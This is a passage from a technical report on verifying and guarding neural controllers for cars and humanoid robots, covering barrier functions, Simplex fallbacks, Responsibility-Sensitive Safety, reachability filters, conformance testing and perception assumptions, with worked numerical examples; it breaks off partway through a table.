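People can also write a certificate by hand and then check whether a network satisfies it. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) did this for a car on a highway in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, using a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. Their work is a useful test of how much a proof for unlimited time can cover.

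The model has two cars on a straight lane. The car ahead may brake or accelerate at any moment, within physical limits. The controlled car makes a new decision at least every T seconds and can always brake with at least a known force. Write v for its speed, b for its guaranteed braking, w for the speed of the car ahead and B for that car's hardest braking. The controlled car can avoid a collision if

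gap > v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The right-hand side is the difference between the two stopping distances. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, with b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must exceed 13 metres.

The controlled car must brake unless the gap will still be large enough at its next decision. For an acceleration a, this condition adds (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2) to the required gap. With T = 1 second, the car in the example needs 38 metres to hold its speed and 48 metres to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.

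Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller following this rule never hits the car ahead, however long the trip lasts. They proved a matching result for a car approaching from behind. Both proofs hold for any speed limit, reaction time and braking force. KeYmaera X checked each main proof in about 15 seconds.

They then connected the rule to neural networks that choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. If a network picks a permitted action in every state that satisfies the gap condition, the proof for unlimited time applies to it. Engineers therefore only have to check the network's choice once for each state, a problem that network verifiers can handle, instead of following the closed loop through time.

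Neither of the team's two networks passed verification. The original network performed flawlessly in its ordinary simulation, where other cars rarely brake hard, but the verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose a forbidden action. When the team simulated a lead car making an emergency stop and gave the controlled car weaker brakes, the controlled car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

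The team trained a smaller network with frequent emergency stops, and it had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking lead car. By the 3/n rule, its crash rate in those conditions is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Yet the verifier found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions, and simulations started from them produced thousands of crashes. A few of these crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps, since they happened even at full braking and disappeared with finer steps. In almost all cases, though, the crash caused by the network remained.

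So the proof covers the rule but not yet any trained network. Its model of driving has no steering or lane changes and assumes that every position and speed is known exactly. The team checked the networks only for driving behind another car. They included up to three more cars, but only by assuming that each was slower than the next one ahead.

In the networks supplied with the case study, "brake" lowered the car's target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when told to brake. Because braking always slows the car in the written specification, the team had to train its own networks. The team also used the gap rule to override bad choices while the car runs, an approach covered in the next section.

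### How large a machine a certificate can cover

Most verified certificates for neural controllers are for machines with ten state variables or fewer. Yarbrough and colleagues verified a pendulum with two variables in 11 seconds and the robot arm, which has four, in 53 minutes, including training. Their largest model, a ten-variable epidemic model without a controller, took only 77 seconds, so the structure of the equations matters as much as their number.

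Drones are closer to legged robots in difficulty. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports a formal proof that a drone with six state variables stays within a certain region. For a drone with 12, the method produced a working controller, but only tests support its safety. By March 2026, *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* had extended verification to a drone with 10 state variables, using a related certificate that shows nearby paths converge.

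*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) describes a method that uses linear bounds to check barrier functions with larger networks than general-purpose solvers can handle.

Random disturbances make the task harder. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports certificates for random systems with three to five variables. A sample-based version handled ten variables, but its guarantee has a tiny chance of being wrong and may not hold in a small part of the range.

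*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports certificates for by far the largest system, a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, and for a traffic network with 1,000. But the method works only for monotone systems, in which raising one variable never lowers another later on. For example, adding cars to a road now never leads to fewer cars further along. Balance control generally isn't monotone, because a robot that leans further to the right pushes itself harder to the left.

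### Checking only the path ahead

A full check of a certificate mostly covers states that the machine will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate while the machine runs, and only where it might go next. At each control step, a monitor calculates every state the machine could reach within a fixed time, given limits on its commands. If any of these states is unsafe, the monitor checks the nearby part of the barrier function's boundary and triggers a fallback if it finds a fault. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller.

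On the simulated satellite, which has six state variables, the monitor looked up to 20 seconds ahead. It needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the satellite updates its commands every 100 milliseconds. The monitor found faults in the barrier function, which the full check had failed to prove or disprove in two hours. It reported a fault in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead.

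This approach gives up the unlimited guarantee. Engineers know that the certificate holds for the next few seconds, but not that it will hold for the whole trip. A warning is also useful only if the machine has a safe response and enough time to carry it out, which a biped in mid-stride may not have.

### Certificates for walking

Most of these methods, including the one by Yarbrough and colleagues, assume smooth motion around one resting state. A walking robot has neither, because it repeats a cycle of steps and each landing changes its motion abruptly. When a foot hits the floor, its speed drops to zero within milliseconds, and the shock travels through the robot's joints. Engineers usually model this as an instant jump from state x to state Δ(x).

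A barrier function for walking therefore needs a fourth condition, that h(Δ(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x in the safe region in which a foot lands. A landing can also raise the value of a Lyapunov function V. Suppose V falls from 1 to 0.6 while a leg swings. If the landing multiplies V by 1.5, the next step starts at 0.9 and the robot is settling. If the landing doubles V, the next step starts at 1.2 and the robot gets less stable with each step, even though V falls between landings.

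The moment a foot lands also depends on the robot's state and the ground, since a bump makes the foot land early. The certificate must hold through every possible touchdown and liftoff. KeYmaera X can describe these abrupt changes, but someone would still have to find a certificate for the whole robot.

Reduced models make the problem manageable. In the inverted pendulum model, let y be the distance from the foot to the capture point just after a landing. During a step that lasts T seconds, y grows by a factor of e^(T/τ), where τ = √(z/g) is about 0.3 seconds for a humanoid. A step of length s then moves the foot closer:

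y(next) = y e^(T/τ) − s

If the longest possible step is s_max, the robot can keep y within

y_max = s_max / (e^(T/τ) − 1)

For a humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, steps of 0.4 seconds and a longest step of 0.6 metres, y_max is about 22 cm. In the worst case, y grows from 22 to 82 cm and a full step brings it back to 22 cm. The function h = y_max − |y| is therefore a barrier function for a robot that follows this stepping rule, and the proof holds for unlimited time.

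In the same model, a push of 0.5 metres per second just after a landing shifts the capture point by 15 cm, and the shift grows to 57 cm by the end of the step. If such a push can come at every step, y_max shrinks to about 1 cm.

This proof covers only the pendulum model, which has no impacts, slips or motor limits. To apply it to a real robot, engineers would have to prove that the learned policy places each foot soon enough and close enough to the right spot, and that the rest of the body stays close to the model. A training reward for staying close to such a model, like the one Lee and colleagues used, doesn't set a limit on how far the robot can stray from it.

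## Filters and fallback controllers that act while the machine runs

Engineers can put a simpler guard between an unverified network and the motors. The guard checks each command while the machine runs and replaces dangerous ones. The safety proof then has to cover only the guard and the physics, so the network can be any size and can change with every software release.

Prebet and colleagues used their proven gap rule for highway driving to override forbidden choices by networks that had failed verification. Such a filter needs a safe response that is always available, which is much easier to find for a car than for a two-legged robot.

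### Simplex: a monitor, a switch and a verified backup

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It pairs a simple, cautious and proven controller with one that performs well but is too complicated to verify. As an example, a 2001 article by Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose flight computers could fall back on control laws from the older 747.

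The proof depends on a set R of recoverable states, from which the backup keeps the machine safe indefinitely. A barrier function for the backup can define this set. At each check, a monitor calculates every state the machine could reach before the next check, whatever the network commands. The network stays in control if all of these states lie in R. Otherwise, the switch immediately hands control to the backup while the machine is still in R, so the machine never leaves R.

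A car driving at 12 m/s towards a stationary obstacle needs 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 metres to stop if its backup controller brakes at 6 m/s². If the monitor checks ten times a second and the network can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car could cover 1.2 metres and reach 12.3 m/s before the next check. It would then need 12.6 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch to the backup when the obstacle is 13.8 metres away. With one check per second, it would have to switch at 32 metres.

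Needless interventions can also cause collisions, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber had added the one-second braking delay in its Tempe car to prevent such braking. Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the network. If the system switches back as soon as the state is barely recoverable, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, so engineers usually make it wait until the machine is well inside R.

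Waymo's onboard check of planned paths and the separate safety system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA have a similar structure. But Waymo's checking layer is partly AI, so it lacks the simplicity that a Simplex proof relies on.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A monitor for cars needs a definition of a dangerous situation. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule sets the smallest safe distance to the car ahead:

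distance = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the last two are the difference between the cars' braking distances. Prebet and colleagues proved this rule in its multiplied-out form.

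If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking at a rate of at least b within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. If all the cars in a lane do this and the assumed limits hold, none will hit the car ahead. Other rules set a minimum sideways distance, require caution where the view is blocked, and forbid a car from taking right of way that others have not given it.

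The assumed limits largely decide what the rule means in practice. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, with a = 2 and B = 8 m/s², the results are:

| Guaranteed braking b | Response time ρ | Required distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 16 m | 0.6 s |
| 6 m/s² | 1 s | 48 m | 1.9 s |
| 4 m/s² | 1 s | 78 m | 3.1 s |

In dense traffic, other drivers tend to move into a gap of 78 metres, and the car must then slow down to open a new one. A gap of 16 metres lets the car keep up with traffic but is safe only on a dry road with good brakes. Companies or regulators have to choose the values, because the right ones can't be derived mathematically. The assumed limit on how quickly the front car can slow down can also be wrong, because a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than any brakes could stop it.

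A more basic objection is that RSS defines how a car must behave so as not to cause a crash, which is a weaker goal than avoiding every crash. If another driver cuts in dangerously and the car behind responds as required but still collides, under RSS the driver who cut in is responsible. That may be fair, but a more cautious car might have prevented any injury.

The rules also cover only hazards that someone has written into them. For example, Waymo's cars could have kept every required distance while passing a school bus with its stop arm out.

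### Correcting a command with a barrier function

A Simplex switch replaces the network's command entirely. A barrier-function filter changes it as little as possible. If π(o) is the network's command and h a barrier function, the filter picks the command u that solves

minimize ‖u − π(o)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constraint keeps h from becoming negative. If the network's command already satisfies it, the filter leaves the command alone. In many machines dh/dt depends linearly on the command, which makes the filter's calculation a quadratic program that computers can solve very quickly. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, notes that such filters can run in real time, but that valid barrier functions are hard to design for complex robots.

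Return to the car at 12 m/s, now 20 metres from the obstacle. Write d for the distance, v for the speed, b = 6 m/s² for the available braking and u for the braking that the filter allows. A suitable barrier function is the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2b) = 20 − 144/12 = 8 metres

Braking at u reduces v by u every second, so

dh/dt = −v + vu/b = −12 + 2u

With a gain α of 1 per second, the constraint is −12 + 2u ≥ −8, which gives u ≥ 2 m/s². The filter therefore applies 2 m/s² of braking if the network commands none, and leaves a command of 3 m/s² unchanged.

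The required braking increases as the margin shrinks. After a second of the minimum braking, the car is travelling at 8.8 m/s and must brake at 4 m/s². In general, the car must satisfy u ≥ b(1 − αh/v). This minimum never exceeds b while h is positive, so the car can always comply.

The car can always brake as hard as the filter requires if b is right. On ice that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 144/6 = 24 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s even if it braked as hard as possible from the start. The filter still calculates a margin of 8 metres because its formula uses the dry-road value of b. At first it requires 2 m/s², which the ice allows, so the error isn't apparent. After about 0.4 seconds the required braking exceeds 3 m/s², and the tyres can't deliver it.

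With b = 3 in the formula, the margin would have been −4 metres, and the filter would have started braking much earlier. But unless the car could measure the grip, it would also leave 24 metres instead of 12 on dry roads.

A barrier function that leaves out the machine's limits can fail even in perfect conditions. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated an object that moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 1 and must stay within 1 unit of the centre. They tested a simplified barrier function that treats speed as if it could change instantly, so the permitted speed is the gain times the distance to the boundary.

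A controller trained with this filter stayed within the limits in 99.95% of runs that started from recoverable states when the gain was 0.5, but in none when the gain was 3. At the centre, the higher gain allows a speed of 3. The object needs 4.5 units to stop from that speed, but the limit is only 1 unit away.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The stopping-distance formula accounts for the car's limited braking. A more complicated machine may have no known equivalent, but Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can be used to compute one from the equations of motion.

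The margin ℓ(x) describes only the present, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it starts in state x and acts as safely as possible from then on. Some strategy avoids failure forever if V(x) is positive, but none does if V(x) is negative, even if the current margin is positive.

The car's safest strategy is to brake fully, and the smallest distance it then reaches is d − v²/(2b). The h in the braking example is therefore the value function of that model.

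In the notation used here, the equation Li gives for V is

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

where f(x, u) is the next state. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The value is the present margin or the best value available at the next step, whichever is smaller. If disturbances are possible, the calculation assumes the worst one for each command.

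A program solves the equation by updating V repeatedly. Suppose a car is 2 car lengths from a wall, moves 3 lengths per step and can reduce its speed by 1 at each step. The program first sets V to the present distance, which is 2. The first round covers one step, in which the car slows to 2 lengths per step and reaches the wall, so V drops to 0. The second round adds the next step, in which the car slows to 1 and moves another length, so V drops to −1. Further rounds leave V unchanged because the car then stops, having needed 3 lengths to do so when only 2 were available.

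Once V is known, the filter uses it to check each command from the network. If the next state's value would stay above a safety margin, the filter passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it switches to a backup, the command that leads to the highest value.

The program has to do this for every point on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The 29-joint Unitree G1 can move in 35 independent ways, which makes 70 state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid would have 10¹⁴⁰ points. This growth limits exact solutions to about five or six variables.

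### What a learned value function loses

Researchers avoid computing V on a grid by training a network to estimate it from simulated or recorded experience. Chung and Kousik (2026) warn in *ShardNet* that a learned value function may lose its formal guarantee unless engineers account for the approximation errors. If the true value is −0.1 and the network estimates +0.1, the error is small, but the filter does not intervene even though the machine can no longer avoid failure.

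Training also changes the equation. To make learning stable, Li and Zhang's team both add a discount factor γ slightly below one. In Li's version, the network learns to match

(1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), V(next state) }

The first term mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the true value. Even without network error, the discounted result can therefore be too optimistic, though never too pessimistic.

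Suppose a robot will have a metre more clearance than it needs for the next ten steps and then, whatever it does, be 20 cm too close to someone. The true value is −0.2, but with γ = 0.98, which Li used when adapting the filter to the real robot, the discounted value is about +0.02, so a filter that intervenes only below zero would not act. A higher threshold would help, but engineers would have to choose it by testing.

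For small systems, a learned filter can still be proved safe. ShardNet gives a network a final layer that moves each output into a permitted set, so the controller can't break the constraint even during training. Chung and Kousik use a complete verifier to check the learned value function that defines this set. Their controllers stayed safe in every test from the verified states, and the method certified a region more than three times as large as an earlier method's.

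But the tests used double integrators, which are objects controlled only through their acceleration, like the one on the line. The value function was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons.

### A camera and lidar filter on a humanoid

Li built a learned Hamilton-Jacobi filter for the Unitree G1. It checks the commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, not the joint movements. A separate walking controller carries out the commands. This makes the filter much easier to train, but the walking controller has to prevent falls.

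The filter receives camera images, lidar measurements or both, and fixed networks compress these inputs into a shorter list of numbers. One network estimates the value of a velocity command, and another proposes a safer command when the value is too low. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 metre.

In simulation, the robot crossed a room with up to two plastic bins near its path. Li then tested the real robot in ten layouts, each with one bin placed so that the robot would walk into it without a filter. Li later adjusted the filters using 157 recordings of a person driving the robot by remote control and ran the same ten layouts again.

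| Sensors | Simulation: reached goal / collided | Real robot at first | Real robot after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% / 49% | 0 of 10 / 10 of 10 | same |
| Camera | 72% / 30% | 2 / 8 | 4 / 5 |
| Lidar | 79% / 20% | 5 / 3 | 7 / 1 |
| Camera and lidar | 79% / 18% | 6 / 2 | 8 / 1 |

Only runs without a collision count as successes, so the two percentages in each row should not total more than 100. Two rows exceed that, which suggests that the simulated figures are accurate only to within a few points.

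The camera filter lost most of its benefit when it was moved from the simulator to the real robot. Unlike lidar, which measures distance directly, the camera filter has to infer distance from images, and these look different in the simulator. A version that also predicted the robot's next state did slightly better, with five successes and four collisions after adjustment.

Ten runs are too few to rank the better filters or to show that the adjustment improved them. A change from six successes to eight could easily be due to chance, and one collision in ten runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 39%. The comparison with no filter is much clearer, because the layouts made a collision almost certain without one.

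The filter also didn't keep the 1-metre distance it was trained to keep. With both sensors and after adjustment, the robot's closest approach to the centre of the bin averaged 0.68 metres. The task may have made the full distance hard to keep. In one layout, the goal was 2 metres ahead with the bin in between, so the robot could hardly have reached it while staying a metre away from the bin.

Li's results support the claim that the filter prevents collisions, but not that it enforces its own safety property, because a filter can do the first without the second. The networks ran on a separate computer with a powerful graphics card, so the protection depended on the connection to that computer.

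### FAITH: limiting harm when no command is safe

If someone pushes a robot hard enough towards a bystander, every possible command may lead to contact. The constraint in a barrier filter then has no solution, so the filter returns no command. Zhang's team at MIT and Amazon designed FAITH to handle this case. Their filter controls all 29 joints of a simulated G1 and keeps the robot out of a protected region that represents a person.

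A network called a critic estimates H(x, u), the deepest intrusion into the region if the robot carries out command u now and acts as safely as it can afterwards. Negative numbers mean that it stays clear. A second network, the filter, receives the proposed command u₀ and learns to output a command u that minimizes

‖u − u₀‖² + λ max(0, H(x, u) + δ)

where δ is a small margin and λ a large weight. If safe commands exist, the second term vanishes for them, and the first makes the filter choose one close to the proposal. If none exists, the second term still favours the command with the least intrusion.

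Suppose one command has a squared difference of 1 from the proposal and leads to an intrusion of 30 cm, while another has a squared difference of 9 and leads to an intrusion of 10 cm. If we ignore δ, a weight of λ = 10 gives scores of 4 and 10, so the filter picks the first command. With λ = 100 the scores are 31 and 19, so it picks the second. Zhang and colleagues show that an ideal filter's predicted intrusion exceeds the smallest possible one by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest difference between any two commands.

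The walking policy trains with the filter in place, so it learns to work with the corrections. In a simulated driving task, a policy trained without the filter's corrections scored 9 points, compared with 19 for one trained with them.

The team compared FAITH on the humanoid with a barrier filter that adjusts only the walking velocity. They ran 4,096 simulations of ordinary walking and as many in which the robot received a push at the start:

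| | No filter | Barrier filter at its safest setting | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking: runs without intrusion | 80.4% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Walking: task score | 2,428 | 2,182 | 2,365 |
| Pushed: runs without intrusion | 21.5% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| Pushed: task score | 123 | 116 | 80 |
| Average deepest intrusion when every method failed | 0.25 m | 0.17 m | 0.15 m |

In ordinary walking, FAITH was as safe as the best barrier filter and reduced performance less. A less conservative setting of the barrier filter came close, with the same task score as FAITH and about 12 intrusions instead of 2. The robot started each run at rest outside the region, so it could always have stayed safe by standing still. FAITH's two intrusions were therefore avoidable, and a valid proof would have ruled them out.

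FAITH's lead of one percentage point after a push could be chance. The score counts the robot as unsafe if it enters the region it must avoid, but not if it falls, and the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the region when pushed hard. Training also penalized blows to its head and hands, as in SafeFall, but FAITH uses a lidar scan to locate the region.

The team showed a real G1 recovering from a light push beside a stack of boxes and falling away from the boxes after a stronger one, but they reported no success rates. They also state that the controller has no formal guarantee and that they did not measure how badly an impact would injure someone. A shallow intrusion by a fast arm may do more harm than a deeper one by a slow leg.

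### Where a car and a biped can stop

All these guards eventually need a state in which the machine can remain safely. A car can usually reach one within a few seconds by braking to a halt in its lane. Its backup can be as simple as a fixed braking command, which engineers can analyse with the stopping-distance formula.

Stopping isn't always safe, however. A car that stops in a freeway lane may get hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before. Pulling over is better in such places but requires perception and planning, and the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

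A standing biped stays up only while its controller works. A fallback controller can take more steps until the robot stands still, or lower it by kneeling or sitting. Both movements require balance, so the fallback controller may be almost as complicated as the one it replaces.

In theory, the stepping rule for the pendulum model is a simple backup that works if the capture point is within 22 cm of the foot just after a landing. But that distance grows by about 40% in a tenth of a second. If switching to the backup takes that long, the switch has to begin when the distance is no more than 16 cm. The car at 12 m/s travels only 1.2 metres during the same delay.

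According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if it lost communication with that controller. Agility next put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot, which steps in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

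The computer can trigger a category 1 stop, in which the motors lose power only after the machine has slowed down, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The robot Digit keeps its power until it can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

Like Simplex, this design has a simple computer that monitors a complicated one and a backup that takes over. The backup is the weak point. A reliable safety computer can always command a controlled stop, but the legs have to carry it out while software keeps them balanced. If the balancing software or a leg motor is faulty, the controlled stop may fail. Agility accepted that these measures didn't guarantee people's safety and kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

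### Digit 5 and its response to people

Agility wants to remove those barriers with Digit 5, which it presented in September 2026. The robot watches for people and avoids them, stops or sits down. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected", as quoted by Pearl (2026), in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*. The strongest response is the drop to its knees that Tangermann describes.

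The robot kneels before anything has gone wrong, so it makes the difficult movement while its controller still works. A robot that kneels whenever someone passes won't move many boxes, but it loses less work if it responds more mildly to people who are farther away.

The manoeuvre also has to finish before the person is within reach of a fall. If kneeling takes 1.5 seconds and the person approaches at 1.5 m/s, they cover about 2.3 metres in that time. A robot 1.75 metres tall could hit someone roughly its own height away if it toppled, so it would have to detect the person at least 4 metres away, which may not be possible at a blind corner.

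Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility's partner FORT Robotics is working on robot safety with systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors, and with a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot at once. How soon the pendant stops the robot depends on the manager's reaction time.

The detector is a trained network, so the guard is no longer the simple component that the Simplex design relies on. NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's safety computer, partly addresses this in a related design that uses cameras mounted on the building. One program checks whether the images are blocked, dark or unlike the training data. A simple state machine, which is a fixed list of conditions and responses, runs on a physically separate processor and slows or stops the robot. If the images become unreliable, the robot returns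 to its onboard safety functions.

The same state machine can also switch protection off. In NVIDIA's example, it disables an autonomous forklift's onboard safety system inside a trailer while the cameras show no workers in the loading area. This stops the forklift from mistaking the trailer's walls for obstacles, but if the cameras miss a worker, the onboard system that might have prevented a collision is off.

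There is no field data yet on how reliably Digit 5 detects a person and kneels in time, because the robot ships in 2027. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but the earlier models had to work behind barriers. Those hours can provide data on how often a Digit falls or stops, but not on this safeguard.

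## Where a proof rests on assumptions about the real machine

A safety proof concerns a model, which consists of equations and limits that engineers have written down. It applies to the real machine only if the machine stays within them. The safety property and the closed-loop equations from the start of the report have six terms between them, and each is a claim about the world:

| Term | Meaning in the proof | What must be true of the real machine |
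|---|---|---|
| I | Allowed starting states | The machine is in one of them when the controller takes over |
| f | Equations of motion | Friction, contact, wear and delay stay within what the equations allow |
| h | Model of the sensors | The model includes every measurement that a real scene can produce |
| π | The network | The machine runs the same weights that the proof used |
| D | Allowed disturbances | No gust, driver or pedestrian exceeds the limits |
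| A | Unsafe states | A contains every outcome that people want to rule out |

### Testing whether the physics fits

Even a car's brakes don't behave exactly as a textbook formula predicts. Their force depends on the friction between pad and disc, which changes with temperature, wear, water and rust. They also take time to respond. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of 0.14 seconds between command and pressure on a test bench. A car at 25 m/s travels 3.5 metres in that time, so a proof that assumes braking starts instantly would underestimate the stopping distance by that much.

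Engineers can account for inexact equations by adding an uncertain quantity to each doubtful term and proving the property for every value in a range. Suppose a formula predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s², but recorded values lie between 5.2 and 6.3. The proof then has to hold at 5.2, which increases the stopping distance at an initial speed of 25 m/s from 52 to 60 metres.

Conformance testing checks whether such ranges are wide enough. Engineers record the real machine's behavior, give the model the same starting state and commands, and calculate the model's reachable set at each time step. The model passes if every measured value lies inside the set for its time step. If a value lies outside, an optimization program can find the narrowest ranges that would bring it inside.

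According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), a safety property carries over from a model to the real machine if the model's reachable sets contain all of the machine's. But nobody can calculate the machine's reachable sets, so engineers have to use recorded runs, and a finite number of runs can't establish that the model covers every case.

Lützow's team recorded eight stops from 100 km/h, with brakes that were cold, hot, wet or rusted. They fitted the ranges to six of the runs, and the resulting model also enclosed the other two. Both of those were on dry brakes, so they weren't a hard test. The team also gives a formula for how often the model can be expected to enclose a new run:

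expected coverage ≥ 1 − (number of fitted ranges)/(number of runs + 1)

With six ranges and six runs, this guarantees at most 14%. The team acknowledges that a useful guarantee would need many more runs, and also more varied commands, since all eight stops used the same brake pressure.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) calculates that, for a model of a simulated pendulum with five ranges to fit, 500 runs are enough for engineers to be almost certain that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. For 98%, they need about 1,160. The recorded runs must be a random sample of the conditions in which the machine will later work, so 500 runs on dry roads provide no guarantee for wet roads.

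The same paper distinguishes three forms of conformance:

- In reachset conformance, each measured value lies in the model's set for that moment.
- In trace conformance, a single run of the model reproduces the whole sequence of measurements.
- In simulation conformance, the run also reproduces the machine's internal states, which engineers must therefore measure too.

Reachset conformance is enough for a property such as "the trunk never touches the ground". A rule that a robot leaning by 15 degrees must be nearly upright again within a second needs trace conformance, because it relates the robot's states at different times.

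Robots that touch things need a more complicated model. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) uses one that switches between contact modes, each with its own equations and uncertainty. For a walking robot, engineers would need recordings of every combination of feet on the ground, on every type of floor, and many of the most informative recordings would end in a fall.

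### What a camera might see

Engineers can describe a gyroscope's sensor model h as the true value plus or minus an error. A camera is much harder to describe because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. That set would have to include every person, coat, posture, background and kind of light.

Network verifiers usually check one photograph and all images that differ from it slightly in each pixel. But Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a small turn of the camera can change every pixel. Limits on pixel changes wide enough to include the turned image would be too loose to prove anything.

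One way round this is to calculate the image from the machine's position. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that does so for an aircraft approaching a runway, using the geometry of a pinhole camera. Another project builds a scene from triangles and divides space into regions from which the camera takes exactly the same picture, so the verifier has to check only one image per region. This worked for artificial road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges, but the largest scene took about an hour, and a real street is far more detailed.

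A generative network can replace a geometric model of the camera. The network is trained to produce a plausible image from a position, and the verifier analyzes this generator and the controller as a single network. Researchers have used the method for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include those the real camera records.

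Estornell's team instead divides an image into objects and moves each one separately. For a pole balanced on a cart, their program turns the pole through every angle in a range and calculates bounds on each pixel's brightness, then passes these bounds through the network and the equations of motion. The method gave useful reachable sets for several time steps in three standard control tasks, with images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. It works only if the scene divides into known objects, and the team states that real-world use would also require a guarantee that the simulation matches reality.

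Engineers can also leave images out of the proof and assume a limit on the perception error. If s is a car's true distance from the lane centre and ŝ the network's estimate, they might assume that

|s − ŝ| ≤ 0.2 metres

and prove that the car stays in its lane whatever the estimates are within that limit. Researchers call such an assumption a perception contract. It works for perception networks of any size, and more flexible versions let the limit vary with the situation. Researchers have applied perception contracts to lane keeping and to landing by camera, where they also calculated which light levels and sun angles were safe.

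No verifier can prove that a network satisfies such a contract, because an image doesn't include the true distance. Engineers have to estimate the network's error from labelled recordings. Mitra and colleagues therefore warn that these guarantees are valid only within a narrow operational design domain.

### Every strength of fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, reduced bad weather to a single number. In a driving simulator, they took a clear and a foggy image from the same spot and blended them:

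image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The team did the same for night and low sun. A verifier then calculated how far a small network's steering could shift at any value of s. The team averaged the shift over the route and compared it with a tolerance, the constant steering error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds at 20 mph.

The strongest disturbance wasn't always the worst. For a network trained only in clear weather, low sun at full strength shifted the steering by 37% of the tolerance on one road, while a 60% blend shifted it by 187%, so the network would have passed a check run only at full strength.

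The intermediate blends can't explain why this car left its lane on every test drive, although the team uses them to do so. Those drives took place at full strength, where the calculated shift was well within the tolerance. The criterion may have failed to detect the problem because it averages over the whole route, and a car can leave its lane on a single bend.

A blend of clear and foggy images may also differ from an image of thin fog. The team first tried a standard formula for fog, which matched the simulator's images fairly well, but abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. The network could react differently to blends too.

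A second network, trained in clear weather, fog, night and low sun, stayed in its lane on every test drive on the same road but failed verification there for fog and for night. The calculation let the strength of the fog or darkness change independently at each of 133 points along the road, which wouldn't happen on any single test drive. If D contains disturbances that can't happen, a safe controller may fail verification.

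### Limits on drivers and pedestrians

D is hardest to choose when it has to cover the behavior of other people. If its limits are too tight, a real person will exceed them, and if they are too loose, the car may be unable to move.

Suppose a pedestrian stands at distance g from the car's path and could start towards it at any moment, at a speed of up to w. The pedestrian needs at least g/w seconds to get there. A car travelling at speed v, with response time ρ and braking b, needs ρ + v/b seconds to stop. To be sure of standing still before the pedestrian arrives, it may drive no faster than

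v = b(g/w − ρ)

With b = 6 m/s² and ρ = 0.5 seconds, the limits are:

| Assumed top speed of the pedestrian | Car's limit, pedestrian 1 m from its path | Car's limit, pedestrian 2 m from its path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (slow walk) | 3 m/s | 9 m/s |
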